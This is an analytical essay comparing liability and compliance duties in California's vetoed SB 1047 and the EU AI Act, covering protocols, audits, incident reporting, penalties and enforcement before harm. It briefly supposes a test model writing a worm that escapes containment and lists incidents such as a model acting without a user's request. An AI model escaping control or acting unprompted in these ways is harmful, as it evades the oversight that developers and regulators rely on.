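# Liability and compliance duties as causes of industry opposition to frontier AI bills

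## What separates liability from a compliance duty?

Frontier AI bills place legal duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Much of the argument has been over California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, and the European Union's AI Act, which is in force. Technology companies, their investors and their trade associations fought parts of both. A common explanation for the fight over SB 1047 is liability, meaning that developers might have to pay for harm that their models helped to cause. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported opponents' complaint that the bill left developers afraid of legal responsibility for what their customers did with a model. Liability is a plausible explanation, but the bill also contained many compliance duties, which applied whether or not anyone came to harm,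 and companies may have disliked those just as much.

### Duties before harm, payment after it

A compliance duty is a legal duty to do or document something whether or not anyone comes to harm. Many places require car owners to have their brakes and lights inspected at fixed intervals. An owner who skips the inspection can get a fine even if the brakes are perfect and the car has never hit anything.

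Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm, or to face a lawsuit over it, after it has happened. The Congressional Research Service (2019), which briefs members of the US Congress, gives the example of an employee who carelessly causes a collision while driving a company car for work. The people injured can seek payment, and the employer may owe it. If the employee drove carelessly but didn't crash, there would be no harm to pay for.

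Tort law handles such claims. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to a person or property. Tort law compensates the injured, but it also deters harmful conduct. For example, a driver who fears a large court judgment may get the brakes checked even if no rule requires an inspection. Economists therefore treat liability and safety regulation as two ways to control the same accident risks, as Shavell does in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983).

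Fines complicate the distinction because, like damages, they come after something has gone wrong. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) addresses this by separating the rule that mandates a safety practice, the penalty for breaking that rule, and the damages a court awards after harm has occurred. The penalty requires a breach of the rule but doesn't require that anyone was harmed. When a government seeks a penalty or a court order over a broken rule before anyone has been harmed, that counts as enforcing a compliance duty.

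### Negligence, strict liability and who sues

Most tort claims over accidents rest on negligence. A person or firm is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a careful person or firm would take in the circumstances. To win, the injured party normally has to prove that the injury would not have happened without that failure. Courts are warier of claims for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue, than of claims for bodily injury or property damage. California's Civil Code has long made people responsible for harm that results from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of SB 1047 for a hearing that April, cites this rule as part of existing law.

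Strict liability applies however careful someone was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand and a person blasting dynamite whose rubble hits a passer-by. Both must pay because the law regards these activities as abnormally dangerous. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Strict Liability*, both negligence and strict liability can push people to take sensible precautions, but only strict liability also affects how much of the dangerous activity they undertake. A careful blasting firm can expect not to pay for the accidents its precautions don't prevent if the standard is negligence. Strict liability makes it pay for those too, which gives it a reason to blast less often.

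Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which researchers at a company test a new AI model by prompting it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and does a great deal of damage. If a statute had required the company to check its containment and it had not done so, a regulator could have fined it before the worm escaped. Under negligence, the owners of the damaged machines could sue afterwards, and the court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have found the hole. Under strict liability, the owners would not need to show that the company had been careless, but they would still have to trace the damage to it.

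Fault-based liability matters most for SB 1047 because the bill's final version used a standard of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that ordinary negligence, which is also fault-based, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now. Courts could add frontier development to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, but they rarely expand that list. They also have not settled whether software is a "product", which would make it subject to product liability rules, some of which impose strict liability.

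It is easy to confuse private suits with suits by public enforcers in a debate about "lawsuits". In a private suit, the injured person sues and receives the compensation. In a public enforcer's suit, an official such as a state attorney general sues on the public's behalf and may ask for a penalty or for an order that the company stop what it is doing. A private plaintiff in a tort case must show an injury, but a statute can let an attorney general sue over a missed audit that hurt nobody, or allow a suit only after a disaster. Whether a clause that lets the state sue creates liability or enforces a compliance duty therefore depends on what the official must show.

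In practice, the two kinds of rule also affect each other. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, while they usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. A duty to write a safety plan therefore creates a document that a plaintiff's lawyer may later show to a jury. According to Ramakrishnan, the prospect of liability also gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their own models. A company that objects to a testing or reporting rule may be worried about the cost of the tests or about a lawsuit that uses the results against it, and its public letter may not make clear which.

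### The two laws in outline

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it on May 21 (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). The vote was 32 to 1. The loudest opposition came in June and July, and the margins were narrower after major amendments in mid-August. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9 the next day (Tech Policy Press, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

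In its final form, the bill would have applied to developers of "covered models". These would initially have been models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, along with large fine-tunes (existing models that a developer trains further). Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes the main requirement as taking reasonable care in writing and following a safety and security protocol, the developer's written plan for testing its model and managing the risk of catastrophe.

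The AI Act is a European Union regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. It entered into force in August 2024 and covers many uses of AI besides frontier models. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them or fine developers until August 2026. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a model "with systemic risk", and the strictest rules apply to this class. Those rules require developers to document and evaluate their models and report incidents, with fines for a breach, but leave compensation for victims to other law.

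SB 1047 combined liability with compliance duties, so comparing industry opposition to it with opposition to the AI Act would not show which of the two companies resisted more. The official digest of the final bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), lists a shutdown capability, a written protocol, annual independent audits, statements of compliance and incident reports to the attorney general, along with a power for the attorney general to bring a civil action. Cloud companies would also have had to check their customers. If companies fought SB 1047 harder than the AI Act, any of these provisions might be the reason.

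The political settings also differ. The California bill was proposed in the home state of much of the American AI industry, and the governor could still veto it. The EU's AI Act governs a foreign market of some 450 million people, and since it became law in 2024, companies have been able to contest only its application, timing and amendment. A company might well campaign against the bill and only grumble about the Act for these reasons, even if it didn't care about the difference between liability and compliance.

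Cases in which one kind of rule changed while most others stayed the same provide more useful evidence. The August amendments to SB 1047, for example, narrowed the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred but kept many of the compliance duties. Some later American bills kept reporting duties and dropped new liability, and some European proposals dealt only with liability.

### Who counts as industry

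"Industry" opposed SB 1047 only in a loose sense, because the companies and groups with a commercial stake in these laws had quite different things to lose.

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable models and would have most of the duties. Many of them already test their models for dangerous capabilities, so a rule that requires testing may add little to their spending. They also have the most money for a plaintiff to pursue.

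Developers of open-weight models publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify a copy. Meta belonged to this group as well as to the first. Others in the group are far smaller. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, pointed out to Goldman that public bodies, philanthropic organisations and coalitions of researchers also train models that the bill might reach. Nobody can recall a published model, so if these developers are responsible for what strangers later do with one, they can't switch it off as a company can with a service it runs.

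Investors, above all the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, were among the fiercest critics of SB 1047. The bill would have given them no duties as investors, but they had a stake in the start-ups they fund, many of which build on other companies' models. It would have given duties to cloud operators, which rent out the computing power for training. Several of these operators, including Microsoft and Amazon, are also close partners of frontier developers, so it is hard to say whether they object to a bill as cloud operators or as partners.

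Trade associations were the first to oppose the bill. The Judiciary Committee's analysis for April 2, 2024 lists nine opponents, all of them associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. No frontier developer appears under its own name. One of the nine, the Civil Justice Association of California, exists largely to limit civil lawsuits, which suggests that liability was a concern from the start. The analysis also lists a number of small AI companies as supporters. An association's letter shows what its members could agree to sign, but gives little indication of which members cared about which clauses.

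Among academics, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed the bill, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported it. Their arguments help in judging whether the objections were sound, but they are weak evidence of what companies wanted. Yann LeCun's criticism of the bill is harder to classify because he was Meta's chief scientist at the time.

### How to observe the strength of opposition

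The simplest measure of a company's opposition is its formal position on a bill. Legislative committees in California publish lists of supporters and opponents, and a company that writes in to oppose a bill has publicly committed itself. But the lists are coarse, and it is hard to tell what a company thinks if it doesn't write in. In June 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the regulation in SB 1047 premature in a podcast interview, which is a weaker statement than a formal letter of opposition.

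Lobbying shows effort, but a firm can lobby to amend a bill as well as to defeat it. Wiener told Goldman that some of the industry's lobbyists were trying to "engage constructively", and that he had accepted some of the industry's suggestions. Campaign spending, meaning money for or against candidates, costs a company more than lobbying, so it better indicates how much the company cares about AI legislation in general. Because candidates vote on many bills, it is weak evidence of how much the company cares about any single clause.

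Refusal to sign a voluntary code can serve as a measure of opposition only where such a code exists. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice that general-purpose model providers can use to show that they meet the AI Act. A company that declines to sign does so publicly, though it may still comply with the Act in another way. Companies also threaten to leave a jurisdiction or to withhold products from it. Actually withholding a product deserves more weight than a threat because it costs the company revenue, provided that the product was otherwise ready to launch.

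All of these measure how hard a company fought, but not why it fought. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had an affiliate that co-sponsored the bill, claimed that venture capitalists would probably have opposed it "irrespective of its content". If he was right, the reasons in their letters explain little. An objection to a specific provision is better evidence of motive when we can see whether it fades after the legislature removes that provision. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the AI start-up Kentaurus AI, had read every version of SB 1047 by July 2024 and thought it was essentially unchanged. He objected to compliance duties, complaining to Goldman about vague standards that officials could change overnight and about having to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

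## What would SB 1047 have required, and who could have sued?

Published accounts of SB 1047 disagree about whether California could have sued a developer before its model had harmed anyone. If it could have, the state's suits would count as enforcement of compliance duties and not only as liability. The best evidence is the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to Governor Newsom. Section 22603 lists a developer's duties, and section 22606 lists what the state attorney general could do about a breach.

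### Which models and which harms

The threshold of 10^26 training operations matched one in the White House's 2023 executive order on AI, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed that number, but not the $100 million cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have counted as a developer only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

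Copies and modified versions counted as "covered model derivatives", and the original developer kept some responsibility for them. Read literally, however, the definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excludes the cheaper fine-tunes that the bill's supporters thought it covered.

Most of the duties concerned the risk of a "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

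Harm didn't count under the bill if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explains that the word "ordinary" meant the bill still covered work that required expertise. If a model helped someone build a bioweapon by combining obscure virology papers, the harm would count even though the papers were public. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill.

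### Before training

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to meet several requirements, including reasonable cybersecurity to protect the model from theft and misuse, even by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. The developer would also have needed to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, stopping the training and every copy under its own control. The duty would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded.

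SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections that, if carried out, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to describe how the developer would test for that risk, how the tests accounted for later modification of the model, and when the developer would order a full shutdown. The protocol's requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

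The bill let developers choose their own tests and safeguards, as the supportive *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* stresses. But a developer had to implement its protocol as written and put senior staff in charge of compliance, so it could break the law by skipping a step it had chosen itself. That might tempt a company to promise very little. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi imagines a protocol in which Meta promises only to laugh at safety and security. He concludes that it would meet the bill's definition of a protocol but fail the requirements for what a protocol must contain.

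The developer had to publish the protocol, redacting it only to protect public safety, trade secrets and legally confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the full version. The developer also had to review the protocol every year, publish any material change within 30 days, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was available plus five years. A catch-all provision required the developer to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

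### Before use or release

A second set of duties would have applied before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. This included other internal uses, so a company would have had to meet these duties before its engineers started writing its software with a new, unreleased model.

The developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to record the tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to specify the tests before training. Calvin explains that the legislature moved this requirement later because testing is iterative and a developer may not know in advance which tests it will need.

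The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model. The bill would have barred developers from using or releasing a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The developer itself would have judged whether a model's risk was unreasonable, because no state official would have had to approve the release and the first statement of compliance was due within 30 days after the model went into use. If the attorney general disagreed with the developer, a court would have had to decide.

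### After release

SB 1047 would have required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards every year. From January 1, 2026, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance, and to publish a redacted audit report. The Government Operations Agency would have had until January 1, 2027 to issue binding rules for these audits, so the first ones might have taken place without those rules.

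A developer would also have had to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The signer would have had to assess what critical harms the model might cause, how likely the protocol was to fall short, and how the company had verified its compliance. An earlier draft required these certifications to be made under penalty of perjury.

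Developers would have had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it. An incident meant an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Examples included the theft of a model's weights, a serious failure of the controls around a model, and a model acting on its own without a user's request.

The bill also included duties outside section 22603. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether those customers intended to train one, and be able to shut down the resources they were using. The bill set the threshold for such a cluster at 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

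The other group would have protected whistleblowers. Developers could not have stopped employees from telling the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner about a breach, or about a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. They would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

### What the attorney general could ask for

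Section 22606 would have let the attorney general sue over "a violation of this chapter". The largest fines were for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For these, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for any later one. Courts would have calculated that cost from average cloud prices at the time of training, regardless of what the developer actually paid.

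A developer whose training compute cost $200 million would have faced a penalty of at most $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. These caps would not have depended on the size of the harm.

The harm needed to trigger this penalty was also much smaller than a critical harm. The bill required only a violation that caused bodily harm, property damage or theft, and it set no minimum for the harm, although Thezvi's short summary describes the fines as following a critical harm. Even the theft of a model's weights after the developer had neglected cybersecurity might have qualified.

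Smaller fines did not depend on harm. Cloud operators that failed to check their customers, and auditors who broke the audit rules, faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. Fortune (2024) presented the $50,000 and $100,000 figures as the bill's general penalties, which greatly understated what a developer could owe. The auditor clause also appears to contain a drafting error, because it cites the paragraph on publishing audit reports instead of the one that bans misrepresentation by auditors.

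The attorney general could also seek damages and punitive damages, an extra sum intended to punish. The bill did not cap damages, and it did not specify whose losses the state could claim or how the money would reach the victims. For a large disaster, damages would probably have mattered far more than the penalty.

Suppose the developer with the $200 million model had promised in its protocol to test whether the model could help with attacks on power grids, and then released it without running the test. If attackers used the model to do $600 million of damage, the state would have had to show that the violation caused the harm. If the state succeeded, the penalty could reach $20 million, but the damages could be hundreds of millions.

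A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If most frontier developers had adopted a costly safeguard, a company without it would have been easier to sue. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so even an excellent protocol would not have provided a safe harbour.

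Two more clauses would have made liability hard to avoid. The first would have voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A developer could not, for instance, have made a start-up agree to cover the developer's liability as a condition of using its model. The second would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would otherwise frustrate recovery. This would have applied to a parent company that placed a risky model in a subsidiary with no assets.

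### Could the state have sued before any harm?

Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) complained in *California SB 1047* that after the August amendments the attorney general could sue a developer only once a model had caused harm. They run the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wanted a stronger bill. KQED reported that Wiener had removed text that would have let the state sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. According to an account published by Consumer Watchdog, even an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, was available only "after an event".

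The enrolled text doesn't support these readings. Among the listed remedies, only the large civil penalty has a condition about harm, and even there an imminent risk to public safety is enough. The entry for court orders reads only "Injunctive or declaratory relief". Applying the harm condition to the whole section would also be odd, because the section includes fines for cloud operators that fail to check their customers, and that failure need not hurt anyone.

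Anthropic read the bill the same way. In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "substantially improved". But it objected that the attorney general could still enforce the entire bill by injunction "before any harm has occurred", as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* may show how the confusion arose. It described the amendments as limiting "civil actions" to cases of harm, imminent risk or interference with whistleblowers, then added that the attorney general could also seek injunctions. An injunction also requires a civil action, so the amendments had limited the penalty rather than civil actions.

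This power may have been of limited use. According to Calvin, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so one would have been hard to get. He cites no case for this, and his organisation had an interest in making the bill look moderate, but thezvi also expected injunctions to be hard to get. If they are right, the attorney general would have been unlikely to win an injunction over a late compliance statement. The case would have been much stronger against a developer about to release a model that its own tests had shown could help people make a biological weapon.

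The amendments also removed examples of what a court could order a developer to do. The July version let a court order a developer to modify, fully shut down or delete a model, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The final version kept "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so it did not clearly rule out those orders.

### Who else could have sued?

Only the attorney general could have brought a civil action under Section 22606. The bill would have given people injured by a model no new right to sue, but they could still have brought an ordinary negligence claim because it expressly preserved rights and remedies under existing law. An employee who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for a temporary or preliminary order. The July version would also have let the Labor Commissioner enforce the whistleblower provisions. Under the final text, the Commissioner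 would have received disclosures from employees and could have published complaints.

### Sorting the provisions

The table below sorts the provisions that affected companies and leaves out definitions and the duties of state agencies. Almost any breach that caused harm could have led to a claim for damages, so that possibility alone doesn't put a duty under "both". A duty gets that label if it depends on reasonableness, because a court would then decide whether the developer had been careful enough in cases brought before harm as well as after it. A remedy gets the label if it could apply both before and after harm.

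| Provision | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, 22603(a)(1) | Both | The protections must be reasonable |
| Shutdown capability, 22603(a)(2) | Compliance duty | The developer either has it or lacks it |
| Protocol: write, follow, review, keep and publish, 22603(a)(3)–(7) | Compliance duty | Applies without harm, though a court may later use the protocol to judge care |
| Other appropriate measures, 22603(a)(8) | Both | Requires reasonable care |
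| Risk assessment and test records, 22603(b)(1)–(2) | Compliance duty | Requires testing and documents |
| Safeguards and attribution, 22603(b)(3)–(4) | Both | Requires reasonable care |
| Ban on use or release, 22603(c) | Both | Depends on whether the risk is unreasonable |
| Annual re-evaluation and audit, 22603(d)–(e) | Compliance duty | Applies every year, with or without harm |
| Compliance statements and incident reports, 22603(f)–(h) | Compliance duty | Requires disclosure to the attorney general |
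| Considering official guidance and industry practice, 22603(i) | Compliance duty | Applies while the developer carries out its other duties |
| Cloud customer checks, 22604 | Compliance duty | Carries fines without harm |
| Penalty of 10% or 30% of compute cost, 22606(a)(1) | Both | Needs harm or an imminent risk |
| Fines for whistleblower, cloud and audit violations, 22606(a)(2)–(3) | Compliance duty | Punishes the breach itself |
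| Injunctions and declarations, 22606(a)(4) | Compliance duty | Enforces the rules and needs no harm |
| Damages and punitive damages, 22606(a)(5) | Liability | Requires payment after harm |
| Legal fees and other relief, 22606(a)(6)–(7) | Both | Can accompany either kind of case |
| Factors for judging reasonable care, 22606(b) | Both | Guides courts before and after harm |
| Void contract terms and affiliate liability, 22606(c) | Both | Decides who pays damages or penalties |
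| Bans on silencing or punishing staff, 22607(a)–(b) | Both | Carries fines, and a harmed employee can go to court |
| Staff notices and reporting channel, 22607(d)–(e) | Compliance duty | Applies even if nobody complains |
| Other law preserved, 22606(e) and 22608 | Liability | Keeps existing claims for harm and creates none |

The legislature could have deleted the damages clause, kept every duty in section 22603, and enforced those duties through injunctions. Removing liability from the reasonable-care provisions would have been harder, because an injured person might still have cited them in an ordinary negligence suit.

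## What does the AI Act require, and what follows a breach?

The AI Act gives developers of the most capable models many of the same compliance duties as SB 1047, but it has no damages clause and its fines are much larger. The European Commission can punish a breach even if it has hurt nobody. The Act calls these companies "providers" because its duties apply to companies that supply a model in the EU. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its offices (reproduced with the latest amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

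### Duties for every general-purpose model

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test, under which a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That compute threshold is a thousand times lower than SB 1047's, so these basic duties apply to many companies that the California bill would not have covered.

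The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to write technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. For example, a start-up that uses someone else's model to screen job applicants has its own duties under the Act and would struggle to meet them if it knew nothing about the model.

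Article 53 also requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

A model can belong to the systemic-risk class even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* bases the class on "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes a model has if its training exceeded that number. It also lets the Commission add models below the number, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The class has no cost threshold. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations would fall into the European class but outside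 SB 1047.

Under the Act's wording, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, providers must test the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous. Providers must also assess and mitigate EU-level systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model, and they must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

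The last duty is adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains. A provider that guarded its network well but did not control access to its data centre could be in breach. Providers must also notify the Commission when they are developing a model of this class.

These are all compliance duties. Terms like "state of the art" and "adequate" are about as open to interpretation as "reasonable care" was in California's SB 1047, so anyone who opposed that bill because its standards were vague had grounds to object to the Act for the same reason.

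### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary Code of Practice makes these duties more specific. Independent experts prepared it, and it came out in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, was one of the chairs responsible for its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

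A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risks. The framework should include a "high-level description" of the company's current and planned measures, according to the Code as quoted by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It serves much the same purpose as the safety and security protocol in SB 1047.

The provider then prepares a Model Report, which applies the framework to a particular model. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics and how the provider assessed and mitigated the risks. The provider must give the AI Office the report before putting the model on the market, but doesn't have to wait for approval. The regulator therefore receives information earlier under the Code than it would have under SB 1047, which required a statement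 of compliance only after the model went into use.

The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports, whereas Article 55 of the Act requires only that they be made "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that its model has caused or may have caused. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, though it attributes these deadlines to the Act itself. The longest deadline is 15 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). After the first report, the signatory must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

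These reports must explain what happened, who suffered harm, what part the model played and what the root cause was. Signatories must also look for incidents in press coverage, research papers and databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them.

SB 1047's 72-hour deadline was shorter than most of these, though a day longer than the one for critical infrastructure. SB 1047 also covered near misses, whereas most of the European categories involve harm that has already occurred. But those categories include much smaller harms, such as serious injury to one person's health or a violation of fundamental rights.

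### What the Commission can do about a breach

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). It can ask for documents and information, and get access to a model to evaluate it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may request measures to reduce a systemic risk too, but only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

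A provider that ignores a request from the European Commission can be fined. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* reads this as the turnover of the whole corporate group. The same maximum applies to a provider that breaks its duties under the Act, refuses access to its model, or gives the Commission incomplete or misleading information.

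To fine a provider, the Commission has to find that it broke the rule intentionally or negligently. The Commission doesn't need to show that the breach harmed anyone, because negligence here refers to how the provider came to break the rule. When it sets the amount, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code. The provider can respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission decides. It can then challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

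Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred, but he could not himself have ordered a company to do anything. Under the AI Act, the Commission requests action from the provider, judges whether the provider has complied and sets the fine, and the court becomes involved afterwards. If the main worry about SB 1047 was enforcement before harm, that worry applies more strongly to the AI Act.

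Articles 53, 55, 93 and 101 give nobody a claim for damages. A company that builds on a model can complain to the Commission if it thinks the provider has broken the rules, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. The complaint may lead to a fine, but it does not entitle the company to compensation. Anyone seeking to recover a loss must rely on national liability law or the EU's separate liability rules.

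The Act does allow some private lawsuits. A ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect in December 2026, and individuals can enforce it directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But the ban applies to a particular use of AI and doesn't cover whether a frontier developer tested its model properly.

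### The two laws side by side

The table compares SB 1047's final text with the Act's rules for models with systemic risk. It leaves out whistleblower protections. "Code" marks details that come from the Code of Practice.

| Subject | SB 1047 | AI Act | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or large fine-tunes | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others | Partial |
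| Cybersecurity | Reasonable protections before training | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Large |
| Safety plan | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security framework (Code) | Large |
| Testing | Risk assessment before use or release, with repeatable tests | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Large |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | Mitigation of systemic risks | Large |
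| Reports on the model | Compliance statement within 30 days of first use, then every year | Model Report before release (Code); documentation on request | Large |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; within 2 to 15 days (Code) | Large |
| Outside checks | Independent audit every year | The Commission can evaluate the model | Partial |
| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and every copy the developer controls | The Commission can request withdrawal or recall | Small |
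| Cloud customers | Checks on who is training large models | No such duty in these articles | None |
| Downstream companies | No such duty | Information on capabilities and limits | None |
| Copyright and training data | No such duty | Copyright policy and public summary | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; needs harm or imminent risk | 3% of turnover or €15 million; needs no harm | Small |
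| Damages | Available to the state, with no cap | None under these articles | None |

The overlap is largest in testing, safeguards, security and reporting, where a developer does most of its safety work. A company that disliked SB 1047 because it would have to test its models had the same reason to dislike Article 55. The Act was already law when California's legislature voted on the final bill in August 2024, so any developer that planned to sell in Europe would have had to prepare for most of this work anyway. The California bill would therefore have added less to that developer's costs than a list of the bill's duties suggests, though the developer would still have had to satisfy two authorities that used different forms and definitions.

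The provisions that appeared only in SB 1047 are therefore more likely causes of the opposition. They include damages, but also the annual audit, the shutdown capability and the checks on cloud customers.

### One inadequate evaluation under both laws

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion a year spends $200 million on computing power to train a model that both laws cover. Before release, it runs a brief, careless test of whether the model can help with cyberattacks and misses that the model can plan an attack on a power grid. It then releases the model in California and the EU.

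Even before anything bad happens, the European Commission could find that the company had negligently broken its duty to evaluate the model. The maximum fine would be 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million. The Commission would probably impose a smaller fine, since fines have to be proportionate, but it could also request that the company withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem.

In California, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $20 million, one-thirtieth of the European figure. A court could impose it only if the violation amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A court might accept that a public model able to plan attacks on the grid meets this condition. If the court didn't, the attorney general could seek only an injunction.

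Now suppose that attackers use the model to black out several cities and cause $3 billion of damage. The maximum European fine would still be $600 million. The Commission would have more reason to impose a fine near that maximum because the breach was graver, but none of the money would go to the victims under these articles.

In California the penalty would still be at most $20 million, but the state could now also seek damages. If the state proved that the careless test caused the whole loss, and a court let it recover all of it, the company would owe up to $3.02 billion before any punitive damages. Both conditions are uncertain, because the company would argue that the attackers were to blame or that a better test would not have stopped them, and the bill did not specify whose losses the state could claim.

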